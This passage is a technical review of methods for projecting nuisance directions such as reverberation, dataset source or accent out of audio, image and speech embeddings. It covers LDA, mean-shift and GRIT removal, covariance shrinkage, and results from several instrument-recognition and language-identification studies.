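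GRIT outperformed the consistency penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons, which seems to conflict with Karam and Campbell's finding that a penalty works better than removal. But Karam and Campbell penalized only the leading directions, while the consistency penalty acts on every direction in which the pairs differ, including noise. The result also depends on the number of pairs. On CueMNIST, the penalty scored 63.8% and GRIT 60.5% with 64 pairs, but with 4,096 pairs the penalty scored 71.4% and GRIT 80.0%. A penalty is safer when the directions are poorly estimated, because the classifier can still give them some weight.

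### Two nuisances at once

In the UrbanCars experiment, Bai and colleagues tested coverage by changing only what the pairs varied, with the total fixed at 256 pairs. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and the background and a second object each match the label in 95% of training images. The worst group here is the one of eight combinations of car, background and object on which the classifier does worst.

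| Pairs used by GRIT | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Accuracy when only the object misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 that change the background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 of each kind | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 that change the object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

Removing one nuisance can make a model more vulnerable to another. Using only background pairs lowered accuracy when the object was misleading, probably because the classifier relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background.

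The advantage of mixed pairs depended heavily on how Bai and colleagues chose r and the other training settings. For the results above, they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires labelled examples from all eight groups. When they instead used validation accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training data, mixed pairs scored 51.7%, background pairs 49.3% and object pairs 44.0%.

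None of these tests included LDA, so they don't show that GRIT is better than LDA. ColoredMNIST-INV might suit LDA quite well if the two classes were red and green images. Bai and colleagues tried no r below 2 on that dataset or on Waterbirds-INV, so they don't report how well a single direction from the pairs would have done.

UrbanCars would be hard for the standard LDA recipe, because swapping the background turns urban scenes into country ones about as often as the reverse. If the classes were "original" and "altered", most of the shift would cancel, as in the microphone example. Labelling images by background type would avoid this, but one direction might still not be enough. In a larger set of background pairs, it took 151 directions to account for 90% of the squared displacement.

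### Large displacements and harmful ones

GRIT and NAP start by removing the directions along which embeddings move farthest, but these aren't necessarily the most harmful directions, since a classifier may give them no weight.

In UrbanCars, changing the background moved embeddings by an average squared distance of 61.0, compared with 16.2 for changing the object. Yet a method that handled only the background had a worst-group accuracy of 56.7%, so the object clearly mattered too, despite its smaller displacement. With equal numbers of pairs, the object contributed about 21% of the total squared displacement. Bai and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance by using 202 object pairs and 54 background pairs, which made the two totals about equal, but worst-group accuracy fell from 71.9% to 67.9%.

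A displacement also matters less along a direction where the content varies a lot. Suppose the mean squared displacement is 9 along one axis, where the originals have variance 100, and 4 along another, where they have variance 1. GRIT would remove the first axis, because 9 is larger than 4. That would delete 99% of the content's variance to remove a displacement that is small compared with the normal differences between clips. Choosing r by validation wouldn't help, because GRIT can't remove the second axis without also removing the first.

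One remedy is to divide the displacement by the content variance along the same direction u:

R(u) = (uᵀMu) / (uᵀΣ₀u).

In the example, the ratio is 0.09 for the first axis and 4 for the second, so the second axis ranks first. When every clip moves halfway toward the mean, R is 1/4 in every direction, so no direction stands out. This correctly suggests that removing a few directions can't solve the problem.

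If every clip moves by the same δ, then M = δδᵀ and R is the same as Fisher's ratio, so the LDA direction maximizes it. Projecting out the direction with the highest ratio would therefore usually leave part of the shift in place, as projecting out w does. Instead, one can whiten the embeddings with Σ₀, remove the leading eigenvectors of the whitened displacements, and undo the whitening. With a common δ this gives LEACE's edit, and with varied displacements it can remove several directions.

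Deng and colleagues used a simpler rule whose only candidates are the principal components of the displacements. They divided the variance of the i-th displacement component by the variance of the i-th principal component of the originals, and removed the displacement component with the highest ratio. This matches components by rank, and components of the same rank usually point in different directions. The rule can therefore select a direction that holds a lot of content, which R(u) is designed to avoid.

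R(u) is unreliable when the content variance is close to zero, because dividing by it can make a trace of noise look like the most important nuisance in the data. Karam and Campbell describe a similar problem in within-class covariance normalization, which rescales every direction by its estimated nuisance variance and can greatly amplify directions where that estimate is tiny. Users of that method prevent this by blending the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. Adding a small multiple of the identity to Σ₀ does the same for R(u), but the size of that multiple is one more setting to choose.

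## How many examples does the direction need?

A few dozen clips can be enough to estimate the mean shift δ accurately if the same clips appear in both classes and reverberation moves them in roughly the same way. The LDA direction w also depends on the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ, so estimating it usually takes several times as many different clips as the embedding has dimensions. For a 512-dimensional embedding such as OpenL3's, that means thousands of clips.

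### Why w needs more data than δ

With D = 512, δ has 512 entries, each a difference between two averages. Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, and LDA uses its inverse.

Inverting an estimated covariance magnifies its errors. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) explain in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that the largest eigenvalues of a sample covariance tend to be too large and the smallest too small. Suppose the embeddings have a true variance of 1 in every direction, and there are twice as many examples as coordinates. The variances along the sample's principal axes then range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The inverse gives the lowest-variance axis about 34 times as much weight as the highest-variance axis, although the two should have equal weight.

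This can ruin w even if δ is exactly right. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift*, derived how LDA behaves when D and the number of examples n are both large. If Σ is the identity matrix and we put the true δ into their formulas, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true w is

√(1 − D/n), for n > D.

The true w is parallel to δ here, so projecting it out would remove the whole shift. Projecting out the estimated w leaves a fraction √(D/n) of the shift's length, which is 71% with 1,024 examples and 32% with 5,120. Reaching 10% would take about 51,200 independent examples.

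### Fewer examples than coordinates

The pooled covariance of n examples has rank at most n − 2, because subtracting the two class means uses up two dimensions. If D is larger than n − 2, the sample has no within-class variance in some directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse.

One way around this is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix in the directions that do vary and gives the rest a weight of zero. Another is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix, for instance by adding λI. These can return completely different directions. Take three coordinates, the third of which happens not to vary within the sample's classes:

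Σ = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 0]], δ = (1, 0, 0.1).

The pseudo-inverse gives w = (1, 0, 0). Adding λ = 0.001 gives (0.999, 0, 100), which points almost entirely along the third coordinate. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches the part of δ that lies where the sample has no variance, which is perpendicular to the pseudo-inverse direction. A very large λ gives a vector close to a multiple of δ.

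With enough data, the total covariance T is interchangeable with Σ because T⁻¹δ and Σ⁻¹δ point the same way. Krijthe and Loog (2016) note in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* that this need not hold when there are fewer examples than coordinates. In the example, using the pseudo-inverse of T gives the direction (0, 0, 1), up to scale, while using the pseudo-inverse of Σ gives (1, 0, 0).

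Users may not notice which version they have. In the Python library scikit-learn, the default "svd" solver for *LinearDiscriminantAnalysis* discards directions with almost no variance and doesn't allow shrinkage, which requires the "lsqr" or "eigen" solver. According to the code in *discriminant_analysis.py*, "svd" also divides each coordinate by its within-class standard deviation before discarding anything, while "lsqr" doesn't. This rescaling matters only when Σ has no inverse and LDA uses a pseudo-inverse instead. Two people could therefore fit unshrunk LDA to the same clips in scikit-learn with different solvers and project out different directions.

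### The error peak

Adding examples can make pseudo-inverse LDA worse, an effect first observed in 1989, according to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022). As the number of examples n rises toward the embedding dimension D, the pseudo-inverse uses more directions, and the added ones have tiny variances that are poorly estimated from the sample. Error peaks when n is close to D, then falls as n increases further.

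The table applies the formulas of Cheng and colleagues to D = 512, with independent examples, identity covariance, equally common classes and class means 3 standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier would misclassify 7% of examples.

| Total examples | Pseudo-inverse LDA | LDA with λ = 1 | Mean shift δ as the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 35% | 20% | 18% |
| 256 | 29% | 16% | 14% |
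| 512 | 50% | 12% | 11% |
| 640 | 28% | 11% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 17% | 10% | 9% |
| 5,120 | 8% | 7% | 7% |

Pseudo-inverse LDA does about as well with 256 examples as with 640, but with 512 it is no better than guessing. Setting λ = 1 removes this peak in error, while Cheng and colleagues found that λ = 0.0001 only lowers it. The mean shift does best here because the coordinates have no correlations to correct for. With strongly correlated coordinates and enough data, LDA would be more accurate than the mean shift.

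Krijthe and Loog traced the peak to the inverse covariance. In simulations with 50 coordinates, they used extra examples to improve only the covariance estimate, not the class means. Before the peak, the error rose faster than when the same examples improved both. When they held the number of inverted directions fixed, extra examples tended to lower the error. So embedding many unlabelled clips to better estimate Σ can raise the error if the software uses a pseudo-inverse.

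Bickel and Levina (2004) proved in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* that if the dimension D grows faster than the number of examples n, the worst-case error of pseudo-inverse LDA tends to 50%, even though the true classes stay a fixed distance apart. The pseudo-inverse uses only the roughly n principal axes along which the sample varies. The proof uses the identity covariance, for which these axes point in random directions, so on average they capture only about n/D of the squared length of δ, the difference between the class means.

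They compared LDA with the independence rule, or naive Bayes, which ignores correlations and divides each coordinate of δ by its own variance. Its worst-case error stays below 50% as long as n is large compared with log D and the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix aren't too unequal. On a set of leukemia data, where the largest eigenvalue was roughly 30 times the smallest nonzero one, falsely assuming that the coordinates were uncorrelated worked much better than estimating the correlations, as LDA does.

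The failure Bickel and Levina describe comes from estimating the covariance, since their conditions let them estimate the class means accurately. But *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) shows that when D is far larger than n, errors in the estimated means push LDA's misclassification rate toward 50% even if Σ is known exactly. How much this matters for nuisance removal depends on where the two classes come from.

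### Matched pairs and unrelated collections

If both classes contain the same m clips, each clip's content appears in both means and cancels, so the estimated mean shift is the average of the m displacements. The covariance of its error is Cov(d)/m, where d is the displacement of one clip. For a given m, the error therefore depends only on how much the displacements differ.

When the two collections of n₀ and n₁ clips are unrelated, the ordinary variation between clips, such as between a cello and a guitar or a loud passage and a quiet one, doesn't cancel and adds to the error of the estimate. The covariance of the error is Σ₀/n₀ + Σ₁/n₁, where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the two collections.

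Suppose that D = 512, the covariance is the identity, the true shift has length 1, and each class has 288 unpaired examples. Each coordinate of the estimated shift has an error variance of 1/288 + 1/288 = 0.0069. That looks small, but over 512 coordinates it adds up to 3.56, so the error is about 1.89 long, nearly twice the length of the shift. In a space this large a random error is almost at right angles to δ, so the estimate has a squared length of about 1 + 3.56 = 4.56. Its cosine with the true shift is

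1/√4.56 = 0.47.

Projecting out this estimate leaves 88% of the true shift. LDA does worse because 576 examples in 512 dimensions is close to the error peak. The cosine for the LDA direction falls to about 0.16, and projecting that direction out leaves 99% of the shift.

Suppose the same 288 clips appear in both classes, and their displacements vary around δ with a total variance of 1. The estimate of δ then has an expected squared error of 1/288 and a cosine of 0.998 with the true δ, and projecting it out leaves about 6% of the shift. LDA's estimate of δ is equally accurate, although LDA never uses the pairing. But 288 clips are too few to determine a 512-dimensional content covariance, so nearly all the remaining error in w comes from Σ⁻¹.

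In the unpaired design, raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 4,400 examples per class. Enlarging only one class doesn't help much, since the cosine reaches only 0.60 with 288 examples in one class and an unlimited number in the other. Wang and colleagues, who compared two separate music datasets, had 177 to 578 training samples per instrument.

More data also can't fix a systematic difference in content. If one collection is 60% cello and 40% guitar and the other is the reverse, the estimate converges to δ plus or minus a fifth of the difference between the average cello and the average guitar. Projecting out the estimated direction would remove some of the information an instrument classifier uses.

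### Many copies of few originals

Adding ten strengths of reverberation to 50 clips produces 550 embeddings including the originals. Σ may still not be invertible, even though 550 is more than 512. If each strength moves every clip by the same vector, the deviations from the class means span at most 49 dimensions of content and 9 of strength, so the rank of Σ is at most 58.

In practice, displacements differ slightly from clip to clip, and these differences can raise the rank to 512. This is arguably worse, because the software then inverts the matrix without reporting an error. The 50 clips don't vary in most directions, so the estimated variance there comes only from the differences between displacements. If the true content variance along such a direction is 1 and the displacement variance is 0.01, LDA gives that direction about 100 times too much weight.

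Extra copies help average δ over the strengths, but the number of different clips is what matters for the content covariance. Using 500 clips with one randomly chosen strength each would give the same number of transformed embeddings from ten times as many clips. Bai and colleagues' error bound for matched pairs likewise assumes that the pairs are independent.

### Shrinking from w toward δ

Adding λI before inverting turns w toward δ, as the running example showed earlier. The directions along the way are

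w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

Along a principal axis with variance s, this divides the component of δ by s + λ.

With Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and δ = (1, 0), w_λ is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8). The table also shows how much detection accuracy is lost, assuming equally common Gaussian classes.

| λ | Direction | Shift left after projecting it out | Best accuracy at detecting reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|
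| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 62% | 80% |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 37% | 76% |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 8% | 70% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0% | 69% |

Shrinkage therefore improves removal as well as stability. For any Σ and δ that are known exactly, increasing λ never leaves more of the shift behind, because it brings the ratios between the divisors closer to 1. Tuning λ for accuracy would select zero in this case, which gives the worst removal.

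Shrinkage can't correct a poor estimate of δ, however. In the unpaired case with 288 examples per class, even an infinite λ brings the cosine back up to only 0.47.

Ledoit and Wolf give a way to choose the amount of shrinkage automatically. They replace the sample covariance S by

(1 − ρ)S + ρvI,

where v is the average variance. The weight is ρ = b²/(a² + b²), where b² is the expected squared error of S and a² is the squared distance between the true covariance and vI. A noisy S gets more shrinkage, and so does a true covariance that is close to a multiple of the identity. The ideal ρ depends on the unknown covariance, but they show how to estimate it from the data and prove that the estimate does just as well when n and D are both large. The method doesn't assume Gaussian data. In terms of the earlier formula, λ = ρv/(1 − ρ).

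Their method aims to estimate the covariance accurately, not to remove the shift. With 10 Gaussian examples in the running example, the ideal ρ is about 0.36, and applying it to the true Σ leaves 45% of the shift. With 100 examples, ρ is only 0.05 and 60% remains. As the data grow, the estimate of w improves, but the shrinkage vanishes and the residual returns to 62%.

The target of covariance shrinkage depends on the software and its settings. In scikit-learn, the "auto" setting applies the Ledoit-Wolf method after giving every coordinate a variance of 1, so full shrinkage gives the independence rule, not δ. Setting shrinkage to a fixed number instead shrinks the covariance toward the average variance times the identity (*_shrunk_covariance.py* in Debian's copy of the library), so full shrinkage gives δ.

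LEACE tolerates errors in Σ much better than projecting out w does, because its formula sends δ to zero for any w with w·δ ≠ 0. A poor w only makes the edit larger than necessary. With identity covariance, an accurate δ and 1,024 different clips, the part of the mean squared edit that comes from within-class variation is about twice its minimum, but LEACE still removes the whole shift. Projecting out the same w would leave 71% of the shift.

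### Checks on real data

A simple check is to split the original clips randomly in half, fit the direction on each half, and compute the cosine between the two directions. For random directions in 512 dimensions, this cosine has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.04. In the unpaired case above, the mean shifts from the two halves would have a cosine of about 0.12, which is better than chance but still very poor.

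If the mean shifts estimated from two halves of the data have a cosine of r with each other, the estimate from all the data has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the direction it would converge to with more data. For r = 0.123, this gives 0.47, as before. The formula doesn't work for w, because halving the data can move LDA onto the error peak. With 1,024 matched clips, identity covariance and an accurate δ, the w estimated from all the clips has a cosine of 0.71 with the true w, but the estimates from the two halves of 512 clips would hardly agree.

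Directions fitted on two halves of the data can agree closely and still be wrong, because both halves share any systematic difference in content between the collections. Even a perfectly stable w can leave 62% of the shift. The residual is therefore worth measuring too, by fitting the direction on one half and checking how much of the other half's mean shift remains after projection. For mean projection, the residual on the clips used for fitting is zero by construction, so measuring it there is useless.

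All versions of a clip, and all excerpts from the same recording, must stay on the same side of any split. Suppose 50 clips come from a population with variance 1 in each of 512 directions, and reverberation moves every clip by almost the same vector of length 1. With very little shrinkage, LDA finds a direction along which all 50 clips have nearly the same value. It can then separate originals from reverberant copies almost perfectly, including new copies of those 50 clips. But on new clips, no classifier could exceed 69% accuracy if the classes are Gaussian and equally common.

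Finally, one can refit w with λ set to, say, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average variance. Some turning toward δ is normal as λ grows, as the running example shows. But if the direction changes a lot between the small values of λ, and the two halves also disagree at those values, then the low-variance axes are determining the direction, and the sample has too few different clips to estimate them.

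## What happened when directions were removed from audio and speech embeddings?

Two studies removed an LDA direction from audio embeddings, and in both it hardly changed how well classifiers recognized musical instruments. A third study removed a different kind of direction from speech embeddings. Before the removal, a frozen language classifier recognized 14% of a set of Indian-accented English clips as English, and afterward it recognized well over half.

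### Two music datasets

Wang and colleagues tested whether an instrument classifier trained on one music dataset works on another, using IRMAS and OpenMIC. IRMAS contains 6,705 three-second excerpts, each labelled with its most prominent instrument. OpenMIC contains 20,000 ten-second excerpts, with partial labels for which of 20 instruments can be heard. The datasets share ten instruments.

For each instrument, Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to detect it from VGGish, OpenL3 or YAMNet embeddings averaged over each clip. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a random clip with the instrument a higher score than a random clip without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect classifier gives 100%.

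They treated the dataset as the nuisance. They fitted LDA to separate IRMAS embeddings from OpenMIC embeddings, projected out the direction it found, and trained the instrument classifiers on what was left. The table gives the mean AUC over the ten instruments.

| Embedding | Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on the other, LDA direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
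| VGGish | IRMAS | 91.60 | 82.82 | 82.99 |
| VGGish | OpenMIC | 87.95 | 83.81 | 83.82 |
| OpenL3 | IRMAS | 93.26 | 80.56 | 80.56 |
| OpenL3 | OpenMIC | 87.16 | 80.13 | 80.15 |
| YAMNet | IRMAS | 94.65 | 85.01 | 85.01 |
| YAMNet | OpenMIC | 89.74 | 85.47 | 85.47 |

Changing datasets lowered OpenL3's score by 12.7 points on IRMAS and 7.0 on OpenMIC. Removing the LDA direction recovered 0.01 and 0.02 points, respectively. The removal changed scores by at most 0.18 points for any embedding.

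### The cosine diagnostic

Before removing anything, Wang and colleagues measured how much each instrument classifier depended on the dataset. They took the cosine between the LDA direction w and the classifier's weights v:

c = (w·v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖).

A cosine far from zero, whether positive or negative, was supposed to mean that the classifier responds to the dataset as well as to the instrument. Projecting out w makes the cosine zero for any classifier trained afterward.

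VGGish had the largest average cosine and YAMNet the smallest. OpenL3 was in between, but it lost the most AUC across datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenL3 may be sensitive to some other, more important difference between the datasets.

Another reason to distrust the diagnostic is that the cosine between a classifier's weights v and w doesn't measure how much the mean shift δ changes the classifier's average score. That change is v·δ. In the running example, δ = (1, 0) and w is proportional to (1, −0.8). A classifier with weights (0.8, 1) has a cosine of zero with w, yet the shift raises its average score by 0.8. With weights (0, 1), the cosine is −0.62, but the average score doesn't change. The cosine between v and δ would be a better guide.

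Comparing cosines across networks is also risky, because random vectors tend to be closer to perpendicular in spaces with more dimensions. Martel and colleagues give the typical absolute cosine between two random directions in D dimensions as √(2/(πD)). This is 0.07 for VGGish (128 dimensions), 0.035 for OpenL3 (512) and 0.025 for YAMNet (1,024). Chance alone would therefore produce the same ordering of the three networks that Wang and colleagues found.

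### Several directions, and curved boundaries

Wang and colleagues also tried three extensions of plain LDA. The first, multiple LDA, is the version described earlier, which finds a separate direction for each of four genres. These directions aren't perpendicular, so projecting them out one after another could bring back part of a direction already removed. A singular value decomposition solves this by finding perpendicular vectors that span the same subspace.

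The published formula contains a slip. It puts the four directions in the columns of a D-by-4 matrix and then projects out the right singular vectors. For a matrix of that shape, each right singular vector has only four numbers, so it can't be subtracted from a 512-dimensional embedding. The left singular vectors span the same space as the four directions. In *Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings*, the notes to their code, Wang, Richard and McFee trace the slip to the stated dimensions. The directions should be the rows of a 4-by-D matrix, which makes the right singular vectors the correct ones to project out.

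The second extension, kernel LDA, allows for datasets that a flat boundary can't separate. It first maps each embedding with a fixed nonlinear function to four times as many numbers, so OpenL3's 512 become 2,048. The function uses random Fourier features, which are cosines of random weighted sums of the coordinates. The dot product of two mapped embeddings approximates a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off with the distance between the original embeddings. A flat boundary in the larger space corresponds to a curved one in the original space. LDA, the projection and the instrument classifier all use the mapped embeddings. The third extension combines the kernel with the four genres.

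Wang and colleagues ran every method in two forms. The global form ignores instrument labels. The class-wise form fits a separate direction for each instrument, such as the direction between cellos in IRMAS and cellos in OpenMIC.

The kernel variants appear to help in some cases, but the nonlinear function changes the classifier even when no directions are removed. The table therefore separates applying the function from removing directions. Every entry is the change in AUC from the original embeddings, in percentage points.

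| Embedding | Trained on → tested on | Kernel map alone | Map and global removal | Map and class-wise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenL3 | IRMAS → OpenMIC | +1.11 | +1.11 | +1.66 |
| OpenL3 | OpenMIC → IRMAS | −1.09 | −1.53 | −0.57 |
| YAMNet | IRMAS → OpenMIC | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.70 |
| YAMNet | OpenMIC → IRMAS | +0.86 | +0.86 | +0.99 |

Global removal added nothing to the gains of 1.11 and 0.86 points, which came entirely from the kernel map. The largest benefit from removal in the study came from class-wise removal for OpenL3 on OpenMIC, which was about 0.56 points better than the map alone. Plain multiple LDA with class-wise directions improved on the original OpenL3 embeddings by 0.50 points.

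The class-wise form needs instrument labels in both datasets, though. Someone with those labels could instead train on both datasets, which may well improve results by more than half a point.

### Organs, labels and small samples

A projection also can't correct some of the differences between IRMAS and OpenMIC. The organ classifiers lost far more performance across datasets than most others. In IRMAS, all the organ clips are pop, rock, jazz or blues, so most of them probably feature electric organs such as the Hammond B3. In OpenMIC, classical recordings dominate and pipe organs are more likely. Separating the two datasets' organ clips may therefore mean separating two different instruments that are both labeled "organ".

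The two datasets also apply the label "organ" differently. A rock song with an organ in the background can count as an organ clip in OpenMIC but not in IRMAS, which labels only the most prominent instrument. Editing the embeddings cannot correct this difference in labeling.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sample size is another limitation. Each instrument had only 177 to 578 training samples. For eight of the ten instruments, that was fewer than the number of dimensions in an OpenL3 embedding, and for all ten it was fewer than the number in a YAMNet embedding. This makes the LDA directions unreliable, especially in the class-wise fits.

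Wang and colleagues caution that the method is valid only for groups of recordings that the task should treat as equivalent. They argue that instrument recognition should generally not depend on the dataset, but admit that this won't always hold in practice, and it doesn't hold for the organs.

### Original clips and altered copies

Deng and colleagues avoided these problems by creating the second group themselves. They took the 6,705 IRMAS excerpts and altered every one, so both groups contained the same music with the same labels. They used three networks: OpenL3, CLAP (1,024 coordinates) and PANNs (2,048). The four effects were:

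- gain, from 40 decibels quieter to 5 decibels louder
- a low-pass filter, which cuts frequencies above a limit between 1,600 and 18,333 hertz
- reverberation, from a tiny room to a very large one
- bitcrushing, which distorts the sound by storing each sample with only 4 to 15 bits.

They first used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to look for a direction that tracks the strength of an effect. They replaced each strength with its rank, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the direction u that maximizes the correlation between u·x and that rank.

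With a single number to predict, CCA is the same as least-squares regression. The solution is u = T⁻¹c, where T is the total covariance of the embeddings and c holds the covariance of each coordinate with the rank. If there were only two strengths, "none" and "some", c would be a multiple of δ and u would point along the LDA direction. CCA therefore extends LDA to more than two strengths. Like the LDA direction, u is a filter that measures the effect, and it doesn't necessarily point in the direction the embeddings move as the effect gets stronger.

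The directions tracked effect strength very well. The table gives the squared rank correlation between u·x and strength, averaged over instruments. A value of 1 means that ranking the embeddings by u·x puts them in perfect order of strength.

| Network | Low-pass filter | Reverberation | Bitcrushing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenL3 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PANNs | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
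| CLAP | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The one low value, for bitcrushing in PANNs, occurs because the embeddings of a clip nearly coincide at 10 bits or more, so no direction can put them in order.

### A good measurement of a complicated movement

A correlation can be near 1 even when the effect moves embeddings mostly along other directions. Suppose that reverberation of strength t moves each clip by t along a direction shared by all clips and by 5t along a perpendicular direction specific to that clip. If the original clips don't vary along the shared direction, the component along it correlates perfectly with the strength. But that component accounts for only 1/26 of the squared displacement, so removing it leaves 96%.

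Deng and colleagues ran CCA on each clip separately and compared the resulting directions, which would be the same if the effects moved every clip's embedding in the same way. Instead, the directions spread over many dimensions, in most cases about as widely as the original embeddings. Deng and colleagues concluded that the effects don't move embeddings within a low-dimensional subspace.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each clip provides very few points. If the bitcrushing sweep used whole numbers of bits, a clip had at most 12 altered embeddings in a space of at least 512 dimensions. Except in degenerate cases, projecting 12 such points onto a suitable direction can put them in any order. The correlation of exactly 1 for every clip is therefore unsurprising, and small quirks of a clip could change its direction greatly. The differing paths in the two-dimensional plots support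 the same conclusion.

Later work suggests that the amount of agreement between clips depends on the effect and the network. In *Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models*, Katsis, Lyberatos and colleagues (2025) plotted how embeddings moved as they turned up six effects. CLAP's embeddings moved far and in an orderly way, while those of MERT, a network trained on music, moved little. When they applied whole chains of effects modelled on famous bands, the pattern reversed, and CLAP's embeddings moved short distances in scattered directions. The distortion-heavy chain, in the style of Rage Against the Machine, moved the embeddings of MERT and of a third network, Qwen2-Audio, in nearly one direction. The plots are also two-dimensional, which can distort directions, and Katsis and colleagues didn't try to remove any directions from the embeddings.

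### Removing w, removing δ

Deng and colleagues then projected out directions and retrained the instrument classifiers. They fitted the directions separately for each combination of network, effect and instrument. For each effect strength, they trained a logistic regression on the original clips and tested it on the altered ones, then did the reverse. Without the projection, stronger effects usually lowered AUC more.

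Projecting out the LDA direction had virtually no effect in most cases. Deng and colleagues left the LDA curves out of their plots because they lay so close to those for the unedited embeddings. Removing the CCA direction had equally little effect, as expected from its close relation to LDA.

Removing the average displacement raised AUC by about 0.003 to 0.01 (0.3 to 1 percentage point) in many cases, lowered it by as much in some, and made no difference in many others. Removing the main principal component of the displacements, or several of the single-clip CCA directions, gave similar changes but more often lowered AUC.

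Every clip appears in both groups, so the average displacement is the mean shift δ, and the experiment directly compares w and δ on the same data. The result fits the earlier finding that projecting out w usually leaves part of the shift, while projecting out δ removes all of it. But even projecting out δ, which makes the group means equal, recovered little of the lost AUC, so the residual shift can't be the main reason that LDA failed.

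### AUC ignores a shift that all clips share

The choice of AUC probably explains much of this. If an effect adds the same vector δ to every clip's embedding, every score changes by v·δ. The order of the scores stays the same, and AUC depends only on that order. For example, if a cello scores 3 and a guitar scores 1, and the effect lowers both by 10, the cello still ranks above the guitar.

Deng and colleagues applied the same effect at the same strength to every clip in a given test. A shift common to all clips could not have lowered AUC, so removing such a shift could not have raised AUC. The losses must have come from movements that differed from clip to clip, and a projection helps with those only to the extent that they lie along the removed direction.

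The same holds for Wang and colleagues, who trained on one dataset and tested only on the other. They chose AUC because it doesn't depend on the threshold, which differs between datasets. AUC is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but it hides the main expected benefit of equalizing the means.

Vo, Zaheer and Park's (2026) results in *Drift-Augmented Scoring* illustrate the difference between the two kinds of measure. They classified noisy clips with CLAP, which scores a clip by how close its embedding is to that of a phrase such as "the sound of a dog". One competing method they tested subtracts a constant from each class's score, the same for every clip. On FSD50K, they used mean average precision, which ranks the clips within each class. The subtraction doesn't change that ranking, so the result stayed at exactly 33.31%. On UrbanSound8K, they measured how often the top-scoring class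 was correct, and the same kind of subtraction lowered accuracy from 54.8% to about 40%.

Neither LDA study measured the effect at a fixed threshold, which could thus be much larger, good or bad, than the AUC results suggest. For example, if reverberation lowers every cello score by the same amount, a frozen classifier can miss most of the cellos even though its AUC is perfect.

Removing one direction might not be enough, because noise may move each class's clips in a different direction. Vo and colleagues assume this in their own method and estimate each class's direction from text, using phrases such as "dog with background noise". These directions had an average cosine of 0.31 with the actual movement of the class's audio embeddings, and 99% of the cosines were positive. Adding a small bonus for movement in the expected direction raised average accuracy on UrbanSound8K from 64.8% to 69.7%.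 If classes do move in different directions, noise changes their ranking. That change does affect AUC, and removing a single average direction wouldn't fix it.

### Accented English and a frozen classifier

Kim's group worked on spoken language identification, the task of classifying speech by language. Classifiers for this task often misclassify accented English as the speaker's first language. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, found that scrambling short stretches of speech hardly affects the leading models. This suggests that the models rely more on short sequences of sounds, which reveal an accent, than on words or longer patterns.

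Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, tried to correct this by removing one direction:

1. Embed native English speech and native speech in the speakers' first languages, such as Hindi, Korean and Spanish.
2. Train a logistic regression to separate English from the rest, with a penalty on the squared weights.
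3. Scale the weights to length one to get a direction u.
4. Project u out of each new embedding, and pass the result to the original language classifier without retraining it.

The method relies on the idea that a Hindi accent moves English speech part of the way toward Hindi. Its two classes contain different speakers and languages, and neither contains accented English. It does not use LDA or compare originals with transformed copies.

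Kim and colleagues tested five versions of a language classifier called MMS-LID on three collections of accented English. The largest version identified 14% of the clips in Svarah as English, 57% in L2-ARCTIC and 93% in ALLSSTAR. When it was wrong, it usually chose the speaker's first language or one related to it.

| Collection | Clips | First languages | Gain in clips identified as English |
|---|---|---|---|
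| Svarah | 3,035 | 14 | 51 to 71 points |
| L2-ARCTIC | 2,250 | 6 | 17 to 24 points |
| ALLSSTAR | 3,214 | 17 | Minimal |

The ranges cover the five versions of the classifier. ALLSSTAR had little room for improvement. Speaker groups with stronger accents tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.77), with accent strength estimated from how difficult the clips were for a speech recognizer. Results for native speech, in English or another language, barely changed.

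Deleting a direction u that separates English from Hindi doesn't harm the recognition of Hindi, because the classifier has many other coordinates to work with. Suppose it compares the two languages by one number, positive for English, which is the sum of a contribution from u and a contribution from everything else. The values below are invented.

| Speech | From u | From the rest | Total before | Total after removing u |
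|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 0 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Accented English | −2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Native Hindi | −4 | −6 | −10 | −6 |

Removing u reverses the decision only for the accented speech, which was close to the boundary. In this example, adding 2 to every English score would give the same result without changing the embeddings. Native Hindi would still be recognized, at −8. Kim and colleagues didn't report such a comparison, so a simple correction to the English score may achieve much of the gain.

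### Random directions as a control

Kim and colleagues did check whether deleting any direction would have helped. They repeated the projection with 20 random directions and found no improvement.

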